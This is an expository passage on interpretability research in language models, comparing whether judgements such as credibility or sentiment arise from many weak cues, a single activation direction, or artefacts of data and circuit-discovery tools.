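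A distributed network can store a new item without erasing the old ones by changing a very large number of connections very slightly. If all the changes favour the new pattern, they add up to a large effect, which Hinton and colleagues call a conspiracy effect. For unrelated patterns, some of the changes help and others hinder, so they mostly cancel out. Each connection helps to store many items, and nobody can point to the place where a particular item is stored.

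Hinton and colleagues thought that distributed representation was compatible with some localisation. A network can have separate modules for very different kinds of information, such as mental images and sentence structures, with a distributed representation inside each module. They call this "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A language model might therefore compute credibility judgements mostly in a few identifiable layers, even if no single unit in those layers represents credibility.

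*Metric Learning Encoding Models* (2024) proposes testing whether a network stores a property locally, in a few units, by comparing encoding models of single units with an encoding model of many units together. The single-unit models should do as well if the property is stored locally, and worse if the information is spread out. For grammatical and other linguistic properties of short sentences, the multi-unit model did better overall in every layer of the network tested. From the fourth layer on, however, the single-unit models did about as well for a growing number of exceptional units. This suggests that local and distributed storage can coexist in one layer, though the properties were fairly simple and the test doesn't establish whether the network uses the information.

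In recent work on language models, Chen and colleagues come close to the weak-cue view with their Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis. They propose that many sets of connections, with very little overlap, can each produce the same behaviour, and that any published circuit is only one of these sets. But their evidence comes from indirect object identification and similar well-defined tasks. If they are right, distributed computation is normal for every kind of task, so it can't by itself explain why judgements are harder to locate.

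### The arithmetic of a weighted sum

The weak-cue view treats the verdict as

verdict = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is the strength of one cue in the text, each w is the weight the model gives it, and b is the model's leaning before it considers any cue. The verdict can be a logit difference, such as the Yes-minus-No score.

Probability theory gives a reason to add cues in this way. If the cues are independent of one another among credible articles, and also among articles that are not credible, then Bayes' rule gives

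log odds of credible = prior log odds + the sum, over all cues, of log [P(cue if credible) / P(cue if not credible)]

A cue that is 2 per cent more common in credible articles adds about 0.02 to this sum. One such cue barely changes the odds, but 200 of them add about 4.0, which turns even odds into odds of more than 50 to 1. Real cues are not independent. Established newspapers tend to name their sources, for example, so a model that added both cues at full strength would count some of the same evidence twice. Giving each cue a smaller weight partly corrects for this.

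Addition alone doesn't distinguish a judgement from a crisp task, because a transformer's logits are always a sum of its components' outputs. The weak-cue view makes a claim about the sizes of the terms, namely that there are many small ones and no large ones. The effective number of contributors measures this. If the contributions to a logit difference are c₁, c₂ and so on, it is

effective number = (|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |cₙ|)² / (c₁² + c₂² + … + cₙ²)

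For example, a logit difference of 4.0 might come from four features that contribute 2.0, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The squares add up to 5.84, so the effective number is 16 / 5.84, or about 2.7. Removing the largest feature halves the logit difference. If the same 4.0 comes from 200 features that contribute 0.02 each, the squares add up to 0.08 and the effective number is 16 / 0.08 = 200. Removing any ten features lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, or 5 per cent.

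The vertical bars mean that negative contributions count by their size. Contributions of 3 and −2 therefore give an effective number of 25/13, or about 1.9. Without the bars, they would give 1/13, which makes no sense for two large contributors.

The weighted sum also assumes that a cue counts the same whatever else is in the text. But hedging might make an article on early medical research more credible and a report of last night's football score less so. Hinton and colleagues show why fixed weights can't capture this dependence on context, using an invented vocabulary in which "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not. If each letter has a fixed weight, no threshold can separate the words from the non-words by their total weights. The two words together contain exactly the same letters as the two non-words together, so both pairs must have the same total.

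A network can solve the problem with units that respond to combinations, such as "w" followed by "i". A model that judges articles could also have many weak contributors that each respond to a combination of cues. The effect of removing one cue would then depend on the others. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to say how important any one cue is when cues combine like this.

### Why searches miss small contributors

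Most methods for finding circuits discard small effects by design. ACDC, for example, removes connections one at a time and leaves out those whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. Other methods estimate the importance of every connection or unit and keep those with the highest scores. If 200 features each contribute 0.02 to a verdict and together produce all of it, a threshold of 0.05 discards every one. A threshold of 0.01 keeps all 200, which is accurate but doesn't give researchers the short list they wanted.

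When many parts have similar effects, the choice of which to keep can also be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on indirect object identification several times with the same threshold, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. In one version of the experiment, the circuits averaged 353 connections. Only 174 connections appeared in every circuit, while 608 appeared in at least one.

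Researchers also need a great many prompts to detect small effects. A language model's logits for a given prompt are essentially fixed, so a single ablation can measure an effect of 0.02 on that prompt. But researchers want to know whether a feature contributes to credibility judgements in general, and its effect will vary between articles. Suppose the average effect is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.2. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they need

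n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.2 / 0.02)² = 28² = 784 prompts

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the desired 80 per cent power. With the same variation, the formula gives a sample of only eight prompts to detect an effect of 0.2, the size of the smallest contributor in the four-feature example.

The figure of 784 is for a single feature that the researchers chose in advance. If they test 10,000 features and divide the significance level by 10,000 to limit false positives, they need about 2,900 prompts.

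A smaller study, with 100 prompts and no correction for multiple tests, would give misleading results. Each real contributor would have about a 17 per cent chance of reaching significance, so the study would detect about 34 of the 200. It would also flag about 490 of the 9,800 features that have no average effect. It would overestimate the effects of the real contributors it detected, because an estimate would have to be at least 0.039, nearly twice the true value, to be significant. If another team repeated the study with 100 new articles, it would also detect about 34 real contributors, but only about six would be the same ones the first team found. The two teams might conclude that the judgement has no stable mechanism, even though the same 200 features produced it both times.

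Testing features in groups makes their effect much easier to detect. If researchers remove 100 of the 200 contributors together, the average loss is 2.0. If the features vary independently, the standard deviation of the combined effect is also 2.0, and eight prompts are enough. To choose the group, researchers can rank features on one set of articles and test the top-ranked ones on another. Even a poor ranking is good enough if the group includes a good share of the real contributors.

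### Three patterns that look alike

A long list of small average effects doesn't prove that a judgement is a sum of many weak contributions, because at least two other patterns can produce such a list.

The model may use only a few features on each prompt, but different ones on different prompts. One article might seem credible because of its statistics and another because of its eyewitnesses. If each article activates four of 200 features, each active feature contributes 1.0, and the model uses all 200 equally often, then each feature contributes an average of 4/200 = 0.02 over many articles. This is the same average as in the earlier example, where all 200 features contributed to every verdict.

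Brunswik expected human judges to switch between cues like this. The Brunswik Society (2025) explains his term "vicarious functioning" as a person's ability to substitute one cue for another when some are missing or unreliable. For instance, someone judging an object's size will use whichever cues the scene provides.

The contributors may instead be redundant, with several able to do the same job. Removing any one then has little effect, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Suppose ten features each indicate that an article is credible, and any one of them is enough to produce the full logit difference of 4.0. Ablating them one at a time would give ten effects of zero, while ablating all ten would remove the whole difference.

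The sum of the separate effects therefore doesn't predict the joint effect. For two parts, A and B, researchers can calculate

interaction = loss from removing both − loss from removing A − loss from removing B

The interaction is zero if the contributions simply add up, and positive if the parts are redundant. It is very large for the three connections that Chen and colleagues extracted for indirect object identification. Removing any two lowers accuracy by over 68 percentage points, while the losses from removing each alone add up to at most 0.3. But accuracy changes only when the wrong name's logit exceeds the right one's, so additive contributions can look redundant if each is too small to reverse the answer alone. Logit differences are therefore a better measure for calculating the interaction.

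The three imaginary models below all produce a logit difference of 4.0, but they respond differently to the same measurements.

| Measurement | Many contributors on every prompt (200 at 0.02) | Different contributors on different prompts (4 at 1.0, from a pool of 200) | Redundant contributors (10, any one of which is enough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number on a single prompt | 200 | 4 | Undefined, because every separate ablation effect is zero |
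| Effective number after averaging effects over prompts | 200 | 200 | Undefined |
| Loss from removing four of the features active on that prompt | 0.08 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Loss from removing a random half of the pool | 2.0 | 2.0 on average, but anywhere from 0 to 4.0 on one prompt | 0 |
| Loss from removing the whole pool | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Researchers should therefore calculate the effective number separately for each prompt before averaging. A high value on every prompt supports the weak-cue view, while low values on single prompts with a high value after averaging suggest that the model uses different contributors on different prompts. Researchers can detect redundancy only by removing parts in groups. As these randomly chosen groups get larger, the logit difference should fall steadily if the model adds up weak contributions, but stay flat and then collapse if the contributions are redundant.

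Even on clearly defined tasks, a model can switch between connections depending on the input. In Chen and colleagues' search, pooling sentences with different name orders, rather than treating each order separately, changed whether the three connections could be left out. News articles differ in far more ways than those sentences do, so pooling them could hide much more switching.

### How the units affect the count

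Even a high effective number on every prompt may result from the researchers' choice of units. Suppose a single neuron contributes 4.0 to the logit difference. Researchers could describe the same activations with rotated axes, chosen so that the neuron's direction lies at an equal angle to 200 of them. Each of those 200 axes would receive 1/√200 of the neuron's activation and 1/√200 of its effect on the output, so it would contribute 1/200 of the original amount, or 0.02. The effective number would rise from 1 to 200 without any change in the model.

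Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in practice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they looked for the units that make Llama 3.1 8B choose a singular or plural verb to match the subject. Circuits were about 100 times smaller when they described each MLP layer by its neurons than when they described it by the numbers it adds to the residual stream. They suggest that this is because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages individual neurons to take on distinct roles. Nothing comparable happens to the individual numbers in the layer's output.

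Circuit size also depended on the method for scoring importance. With a standard method, circuits made of neurons were somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. With RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when it calculates the scores, the difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness.

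A crisp task such as choosing between "is" and "are" can need 200 neurons, so needing that many doesn't by itself show that a judgement is holistic. Arora and colleagues also count the same neuron at two token positions as two units, so an article of several hundred words could need a longer list than a short sentence just because it has many more positions.

SAE features have the same problem, since dictionary size affects how many features a concept takes up. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses research in which larger dictionaries contained useful features that smaller ones lacked, while some of the larger dictionaries' features could be broken down into features from the smaller ones. A count of contributors is therefore useful mainly for comparison. To show that credibility is more spread out than subject-verb agreement, researchers would have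 to measure both in the same model, with the same units and scoring method, on texts of similar length.

### Where weak cues can meet

The most important objection is that many weak cues in a text don't imply many weak components in a model. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so one neuron could combine 200 cues. Ablating that neuron would remove the whole judgement, and an ordinary search would find it easily. The research on human judgement and the argument from Bayes' rule both support adding up cues, but neither is evidence of how many components do the adding.

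The contributions might also come from many components but combine before the output, as in the earlier example of a hundred components that all write along one direction. Later layers can then read the total from that direction without any information about its sources.

The cues' contributions must eventually combine along a single direction, because the logit difference corresponds to a direction in the final residual stream, namely the column of the final matrix for "Yes" minus the column for "No". Finding a common direction in the last layer is therefore not evidence against the weak-cue view. A common direction found well before the last layer would be more informative, if later layers were also shown to use it to produce the answer.

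## The view that a judgement is a single direction, tested on sentiment

Even if a model combines 200 weak cues, later steps can use the total only if the model represents it somewhere. When a model continues a film review, for example, whether the reviewer liked the film affects the next adjective, the choice between "and" and "but", and whether the review ends with a recommendation. A simple way to inform all of these predictions is to keep a running total along one direction in the residual stream.

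The view that a judgement is a single direction applies the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level properties as directions in activation space. If the hypothesis is true of judgements, researchers should search for directions rather than components. Well before the last layer, they should be able to read the verdict from the right direction and change the verdict by moving activations along it. Much of the evidence concerns sentiment, which is how favourable or unfavourable a text is.

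### The sentiment neuron

The idea that a network might store sentiment in one place predates today's language models. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, which reads a text in order and updates a summary vector as it goes. The vector had 4,096 numbers, or units, and the network was trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews only to predict the next byte, which is roughly one character. After fitting a sentiment classifier to the units, the researchers found that a threshold on just one of them sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096 together.

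Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. The reviews were mostly favourable at +1 and mostly complaints at −1, although some at −1 also included praise. The unit therefore influenced what the network wrote, which a classifier alone could not have shown.

However, *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) found that a classifier did almost as well without the sentiment neuron, and sometimes better. A classifier that used 100 randomly chosen neurons also outperformed the sentiment neuron. So the neuron was enough for accurate classification, but other neurons contained much the same information. We would expect this if sentiment lay along a direction that ran through many neurons, since each of the 100 would carry a little of it and the classifier could add them up. A search for single neurons would then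 be too narrow, even in this network.

### Five ways to find a sentiment direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for such a direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of transformers. They used a template:

I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is

The adjective and verb were either both positive, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or both negative. After a positive pair, the model should continue with a word like "great", and after a negative pair with a word like "terrible". The researchers recorded the residual stream at the adjective for 55 adjectives and looked for a direction in five ways:

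- Mean difference subtracts the average activation for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones.
- K-means sorts the activations into two clusters without using the labels, and takes the line between the cluster centres.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, also without labels.
- Logistic regression trains a linear probe and uses its weights.
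- Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the model's answer as much as possible.

The five methods found similar directions. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between pairs of these directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. A random direction scored at most 0.02 against any of them. Since all five methods used the same adjectives, this agreement shows that the choice of method matters fairly little, but not that the direction captures sentiment in other texts.

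Tigges and colleagues therefore applied the directions to ordinary web text. They asked GPT-4 to label the tokens with the top and bottom 0.1 per cent of values. Depending on the method, the direction matched GPT-4's label for 78 to 89 per cent of these tokens. The researchers checked GPT-4's labels only briefly.

Negation is a better test of whether the direction represents a judgement or only a property of individual words. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", the words "fail" and "doubt" have negative values along the direction in the early layers and positive values several layers later. Across 27 such examples, 78 to 100 per cent of the negated words changed sign between the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 small. The model had evidently combined each word with its context and updated its value along the same direction. The researchers also found individual neurons that write along the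 direction in these cases, including one that activates on "hesitate" when it follows a negation.

### From a template to natural text

To test whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues introduced directional patching. Ordinary activation patching replaces a whole vector, but directional patching changes only its position along one line:

patched vector = recipient vector + (donor · d − recipient · d) × d

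Here d is the sentiment direction, scaled to length 1, and the dot products measure how far each vector extends along it. If the recipient has a value of −3 along d and the donor has +2, the patch adds 5d to the recipient. The residual stream of Pythia-1.4b has 2,048 dimensions, and the patch leaves the 2,047 at right angles to d unchanged.

They ran this test on new adjectives in the template and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review sentences in which people had labelled the sentiment of every phrase. From the treebank, they kept phrases that the model already classified correctly and matched them into 460 pairs of equal-length phrases. The table shows how often patching Pythia-1.4b at each method's best layer reversed the model's answer.

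| Direction | Template answers reversed (per cent) | Treebank answers reversed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Logistic regression | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| Mean difference | 81.8 | 17.4 |
| K-means | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| PCA | 72.7 | 12.3 |
| Random | 0.0 | 0.6 |

On the template, one number per token position determines the answer every time, which is about as good as a localisation result can be. On natural text, intervening on the same direction reverses only about half of the answers, and the four simpler methods reverse fewer than one in five.

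DAS has an advantage because it searches directly for directions that change the answer. Tigges and colleagues warn that it may overfit to its dataset or push activations into states the model doesn't normally reach. But overfitting to the template can't fully explain its success on the Treebank, because DAS wasn't trained on those phrases and the answer words were different ("Positive" and "Negative"). It probably found a direction closer to the one the model uses. If so, directions with cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 still differ in ways that matter a great deal in practice.

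Part of the drop on natural text may come from the patching. The template always puts the adjective in the same place, but in two film reviews of equal length, the praise may come at the third word of one and the complaint at the eighth word of the other. A patch that copies values position by position will therefore often miss its target, so the 53.5 per cent figure could underestimate the direction's role.

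Another possibility is that natural text uses further sentiment directions. Tigges and colleagues let DAS patch along more than one dimension, but the share of Treebank answers reversed fell to 49.0 per cent with two dimensions and 39.4 per cent with three. The extra dimensions learned from the template evidently didn't apply outside it. Natural text could still use further directions, since a template with only a few dozen adjectives and verbs would be unlikely to reveal them.

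The directions transferred to the Treebank best in the middle layers. This supports the single-direction view, because a direction that only reflected the input or output words should work best near the start or end of the model.

### Nine heads and a direction

Tigges and colleagues also traced which heads in GPT-2 small produce the answer to the film template. They worked backwards from the output with path patching, as Wang and colleagues had done for indirect object identification, and found a circuit of nine heads.

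Some of these heads attend from the last word to the adjective and verb, and write the sentiment of those words into the output. Others attend from the second "movie" to the adjective and verb, and store the sentiment at "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own. Later heads attend from the last word to that "movie" and read the stored sentiment.

The circuit and the direction are two descriptions of the same process. When the researchers patched the circuit's activity at the adjective and verb along the sentiment direction only, 58 per cent of the answers reversed and the logit difference fell by 55 per cent. Patching the same places along all directions reversed 97 per cent of the answers and reduced the logit difference by 75 per cent. The single direction therefore accounts for nearly three-quarters of the circuit's effect on the logit difference.

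Researchers can therefore locate sentiment in a few components as well as in a direction, at least in this template. But the template requires little judgement, because its two emotional words always agree and appear in the same positions, with no weaker cues for the model to weigh against them. The nine heads are also an incomplete account, because the researchers focused on attention heads and looked only briefly at MLP layers.

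### Sentiment stored at commas

In a harder task, the model must track the feelings of two people. In one prompt, Carl hates parties and avoids them, while Jack loves parties and goes to as many as he can. Both are then invited to a gala, and the prompt ends with "Jack feels very". The model should give "excited" a higher logit than "nervous". The smallest model that could do this was Pythia-2.8b, and several of its important heads attended mostly to the comma after "Jack loves parties" rather than to the word "loves".

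To measure how much the commas matter, Tigges and colleagues froze the model's attention, so that it could not attend to other tokens instead, and patched in information from a prompt with the opposite preferences. Patching both the words before the commas and the commas themselves lowered the logit difference by 75 per cent. Patching only the words lowered it by 38 per cent, and patching only the commas lowered it by 37 per cent. Because the separate losses add up to the joint loss, the words and the commas seem to contribute separately, and neither seems to be a backup for the other.

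The stored summaries matter more when the original words are further away. The researchers inserted irrelevant sentences about hats after each stated preference and compared the effect of patching the full stops with the effect of patching the phrases before them. Patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases when no text was inserted, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 tokens were inserted.

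To test whether this happens in natural text, they returned to the Treebank and selected reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100 per cent.

| Ablation in Pythia-2.8b | Fall in logit difference (per cent) | Accuracy afterwards (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, at every token | 71 | 62 |
| Sentiment direction, at commas only | 18 | 82 |
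| The whole activation, at commas only | 17 | 81 |
| Random directions, at every token | Under 1 | Over 99 |

Accuracy fell by 38 points when the direction was removed everywhere and by 18 when it was removed only at the commas, so Tigges and colleagues conclude that the commas account for nearly half of the effect. Guessing between two answers would give 50 per cent, so the 38-point fall eliminated 76 per cent of the model's above-chance accuracy. By logit difference, which also registers changes too small to reverse an answer, the commas account for only a quarter of the effect (18 out of 71).

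Removing one direction at the commas did about as much damage as replacing the entire comma activation with an average. If the commas had carried useful sentiment information in many other directions, replacing the whole activation should have done more damage. This is some of the best evidence that the model reduces its assessment to a single number, at least at the commas.

Researchers who search component by component may also miss a judgement if the model combines cues at each comma. The heads that carry the judgement to the last word may then attend to punctuation, which gives no hint that they are involved in sentiment.

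Other work supports the general idea that models store information at minor words and punctuation. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) measures how well the preceding text can be reconstructed from the activation at a single token. Across several model families, reconstruction worked best from determiners (words such as "the") and punctuation, and worst from nouns. But models differ in how much they rely on the information stored there. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) found that full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for answering questions in the later layers of GPT-2. In Gemma, a Google model family, they were never both necessary and sufficient. The comma result may therefore be less general than the sentiment direction.

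### One direction or an average of several

More recent experiments confirm that removing a direction of this kind harms sentiment classification. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) removes an axis for valence, or pleasantness, from three Llama and Qwen models. Performance fell most in Qwen3-8B, by 37.2 percentage points, while removing random directions of equal length lowered it by at most 0.88 points.

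The exact direction still matters. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) compares how adding different directions changes the gap between a model's scores for positive and negative answers. A direction trained on sentiment labels had the largest effect throughout. A valence direction derived from emotions had a smaller effect than the most effective of 50 random directions, until the researchers removed noise from it.

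These results don't show that a model has only one sentiment direction. Tigges and colleagues ask whether they found a universal direction or "merely the first principal component of directions used across different sentiment tasks". They suspect the direction could be split into more specific features.

Suppose a model has separate directions for the quality of a film, the quality of a meal and a person's mood, and each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.8. The average of the three has a cosine similarity of 0.93 with each of them. A researcher who found the average could use it to read and change all three judgements fairly well, and might conclude that they were the same. But the average would miss 13 per cent of the squared length of each direction, and this missing part distinguishes one kind of judgement from another.

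Tigges and colleagues also asked whether the sentiment direction might be the difference between two directions, one for positive sentiment and one for negative. They found a second direction that tracks whether a word is emotionally charged at all. Adding the sentiment direction to it gives a direction for positive words, and subtracting gives one for negative words. Both pairs of directions span the same space, so the researchers consider the distinction ill-defined.

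### What the shared direction leaves out

In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of sentiment a single direction captures. They used GPT-4o to write matched positive and negative texts, because natural ones also differ in topic and style. They started with 221 neutral events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time, and gave each a good and a bad outcome. They wrote each outcome in eight versions, four that vary the tone (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four that vary the audience (specialists, the general public, children and peers), for a total of 3,536 texts.

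The researchers ran the texts through Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each event and style, they subtracted the activation for the negative text from the activation for the positive one. They averaged these differences over 155 events to get a shared sentiment direction, then tested that direction on 33 other events.

Du and colleagues' two main results seem to conflict. The average difference for the new events was closely aligned with the shared direction, with median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975. But in individual pairs of texts, the shared direction captured only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of the difference. They also report that the remainder had 83 to 91 per cent of the original length. This figure is larger partly because it measures length rather than squared length.

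Both results can be true because averaging removes whatever differs between pairs. Suppose each difference consists of a shared part with squared length 1 and a part specific to that pair with squared length 4. The shared part is then 20 per cent of the total. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, averaging n pairs leaves the shared part unchanged but reduces the squared length of the rest to 4/n. The cosine between the average and the shared direction is

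cosine = 1 / √(1 + 4/n)

For a single pair, this is 0.45. The test average for tone combines 33 events in four tones, or 132 pairs, which gives a cosine of 0.985. If the four versions of an event share the same specific part, there are effectively only 33 independent pairs, and the cosine is 0.944. The reported values lie between the two. The high alignment is therefore good evidence that a shared direction exists, but weak evidence of how much of each difference that direction captures.

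Even 17 per cent is a lot for one direction among thousands. In these models, a random direction would capture about 0.03 per cent.

### How much of the remainder is sentiment

Du and colleagues conclude that a single direction doesn't fully capture sentiment, because what remains after removing the shared direction also has a pattern. They tried to identify the tone or audience of each pair from this remainder. Accuracy was 11 to 36 percentage points above a strict chance baseline for tone and 5 to 33 points above it for audience. When they then removed the few dimensions that best distinguished the four tones or audiences, their measures of tone and audience fell to between 46 and 64 per cent of their previous level. Removing random dimensions had almost no effect.

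These results show that tone and audience affect the remainder, but not how much of it they explain. Du and colleagues report that two dimensions capture 90 to 95 per cent of the variation between the averages for the four tones or audiences, not of the variation in the whole remainder. Four averages can differ along at most three dimensions, so two would capture 67 per cent even if the variation were spread evenly across all three.

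Much of the remainder may reflect wording. In the restaurant example, the formal complaint refers to a notification that was "inadequately communicated", while the casual one mentions a "confusing message". Activations contain information about which words are present, so subtracting a negative text's activations from a positive text's leaves traces of those words. Even if the model stored its verdict as a single number, these traces would vary with the tone and the event, since one bad outcome involves a long wait and another a dull film festival.

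A direct test of the single-direction view would split the difference between a positive and a negative text into a shared part and a remainder. Researchers could patch each part separately into the negative text and ask the model for a verdict. If the shared part reversed the verdict and the remainder had no effect, the view would be right, however small the shared part was. Du and colleagues didn't run this test. The closest available evidence is from Pythia-2.8b, where removing the sentiment direction eliminated 71 per cent of the logit difference. This suggests that one direction accounts for most of the verdict but not all of it, although backup components could have hidden some of the direction's effect.

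### Changing the tone and keeping the sentiment

Du and colleagues also tested whether tone and sentiment can be controlled separately. To find a direction for each tone, they averaged the difference between texts in that tone and texts about the same event and outcome in all four tones. They then removed the part along the shared sentiment direction. While Llama wrote a sentence in one tone, they added the direction for another tone.

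The intervention was large. At each step, the added vector was about 78 per cent as long as the activation it was added to. (The researchers multiplied the tone direction by 50 times the activation's root mean square, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions the root mean square is 1/64 of the length.)

GPT-4o compared the steered sentences with four alternatives: no steering, a random direction, a third tone and the opposite tone. It judged the steered sentence closer to the target tone in 564 of 608 comparisons (92.8 per cent), and Claude Sonnet 5, judging the same sentences, did so in 93.6 per cent. Steering was least successful at making enthusiastic sentences restrained, where the intended direction beat a third tone in only 22 of 32 comparisons. The learned direction from formal to casual also correctly ordered 18 of 20 pairs of sentences written by a person.

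The steered sentences kept the requested positive or negative outcome in 150 of 152 cases, but the prompt had stated that outcome and told the model not to change it. The result would have been more impressive if the model had needed to work out the sentiment itself.

The researchers built the steering directions from differences in tone, averaged over positive and negative texts, and not from the remainder of the sentiment differences. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Llama has directions for tone that researchers can steer along without disturbing sentiment. It doesn't show that the remainder affects the model's judgement of whether a text is favourable.

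### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions with two dimensions, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). A furious complaint and a weary one may be equally unfavourable but differ in arousal, so a single sentiment direction could give them the same value.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, looked for valence and arousal in one Llama and two Qwen models. They took online comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions, and calculated a vector for each emotion by subtracting the average activation for neutral comments from the average for comments with that emotion. They then applied PCA to the 27 vectors. In Llama, the first component alone correlated at 0.89 with the emotions' valence ratings. No single component correlated above 0.54 with arousal, but a combination of several reached 0.87.

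Combinations of several components can fit 27 points fairly easily, so a test on new material is more informative. When Sun and colleagues compared the two axes with human ratings of 44,728 words, the correlation was 0.71 for valence but 0.23 for arousal. They suggest that arousal depends more on context, which isolated words lack.

Sun and colleagues then steered Llama along each axis as it answered neutral prompts, and a separate model scored the text for valence and arousal from 1 to 5. Steering along the valence axis raised valence by up to 0.75 or lowered it by up to 0.73. Steering along the arousal axis raised arousal by up to 0.50 and barely changed valence. But steering towards either pleasant or unpleasant text also increased arousal. They note that people also tend to rate strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant language as more arousing.

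This fits the suspicion that a sentiment direction is the first principal component of a larger structure. The emotion vectors differ mainly in valence, so simple methods find it easily. The vectors differ less in arousal, which a search for a positive–negative difference would miss.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found many more dimensions. They trained classifiers on a model's activations to distinguish pairs of emotions, and treated higher accuracy as greater distance between the two emotions. They then calculated a participation ratio, which measures the effective number of dimensions from how the variance is spread across the axes. It was about 17 in Gemma and between 9 and 14 in Mistral. In 16 of Gemma's 42 layers, the first axis stood out from the rest more than expected by chance, which they consider consistent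 with a valence axis.

A participation ratio of 17 doesn't mean that Gemma needs 17 dimensions to judge whether a text is favourable. Choi and Weber compared 20 emotions in Gemma, so the highest possible value was about 19. Their classifiers told most pairs apart with over 90 per cent accuracy, which makes all the emotions look almost equally distant from one another. Equally distant points produce the maximum ratio, even if one axis affects the model's output far more than the others. Choi and Weber also attribute much of the spread to noise and variation unrelated to the task, and do not claim to have found a fixed number of dimensions.

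## The view that the spread comes from the data and the tools

Choi and Weber's count of 17 dimensions in Gemma came partly from noise and from the way they measured distance. The third explanation is that the whole contrast between algorithmic tasks and judgements may have similar causes. On this view, a credibility judgement may be no more spread out inside the model than the choice between "Mary" and "John", and only looks more spread out because researchers study it with messier data and less suitable tools.

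The argument about data starts with Wang and colleagues' 15 templates, which produced sentences that differed in little but their names, places and objects. When researchers compare how a model processes two such sentences, the effects of what the sentences share cancel out, which leaves a short list of parts of the model. Two news articles differ in topic, length, vocabulary, outlet and style, so a comparison between them lists the parts that process topic and vocabulary along with those used to judge credibility.

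On this view, the tools contribute to the spread because researchers can only find features that their dictionary contains. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for plural subjects but none for credible articles. The choice between "is" and "are" will then appear as one large contribution, and the credibility verdict as many small contributions from features that happen to overlap with it.

### How the choice of prompts shapes a circuit

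Researchers searching for a circuit define the task with a set of prompts. A typical method scores every connection in the model for its effect on each prompt, averages the scores across prompts, and keeps the highest-scoring connections. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that this procedure returns a single circuit even if the model handles different prompts in different ways.

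One experiment demonstrated the problem by deliberately mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. The addition prompts looked like "10 + 50 =". In the entity-binding prompts, the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and must say what box D contains. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, which is worse than ablating everything, and the entity-binding circuit reached only 0.12 on addition. But a circuit from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, higher than the 0.60 scored by that task's own circuit.

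The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of the other two. Of its connections, 28 per cent appeared in both of the other circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit and 2 per cent in neither. A researcher could not have told from the high faithfulness scores alone that the circuit combined two mechanisms.

Each of these circuits contained 5 per cent of the model's connections. A model of this size has about a million, so even the circuit for adding two numbers had around 50,000. Rai and colleagues chose the 5 per cent figure in advance, and a smaller circuit might have worked too. With a tighter limit, the mixed circuit might have had to leave out part of one mechanism.

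They then asked whether a single crisp task can also involve several mechanisms. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity (two people or three), the syntax (active or passive) or the domain (names or single letters). They used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant, then tested it on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. The table gives the results for three models combined.

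| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | Pairs that transfer one way | Pairs that transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In GPT-2 small, the model that Wang and colleagues studied, none of the seven pairs for indirect object identification transferred both ways. Their diagram may therefore describe how the model identifies indirect objects in only one family of sentences.

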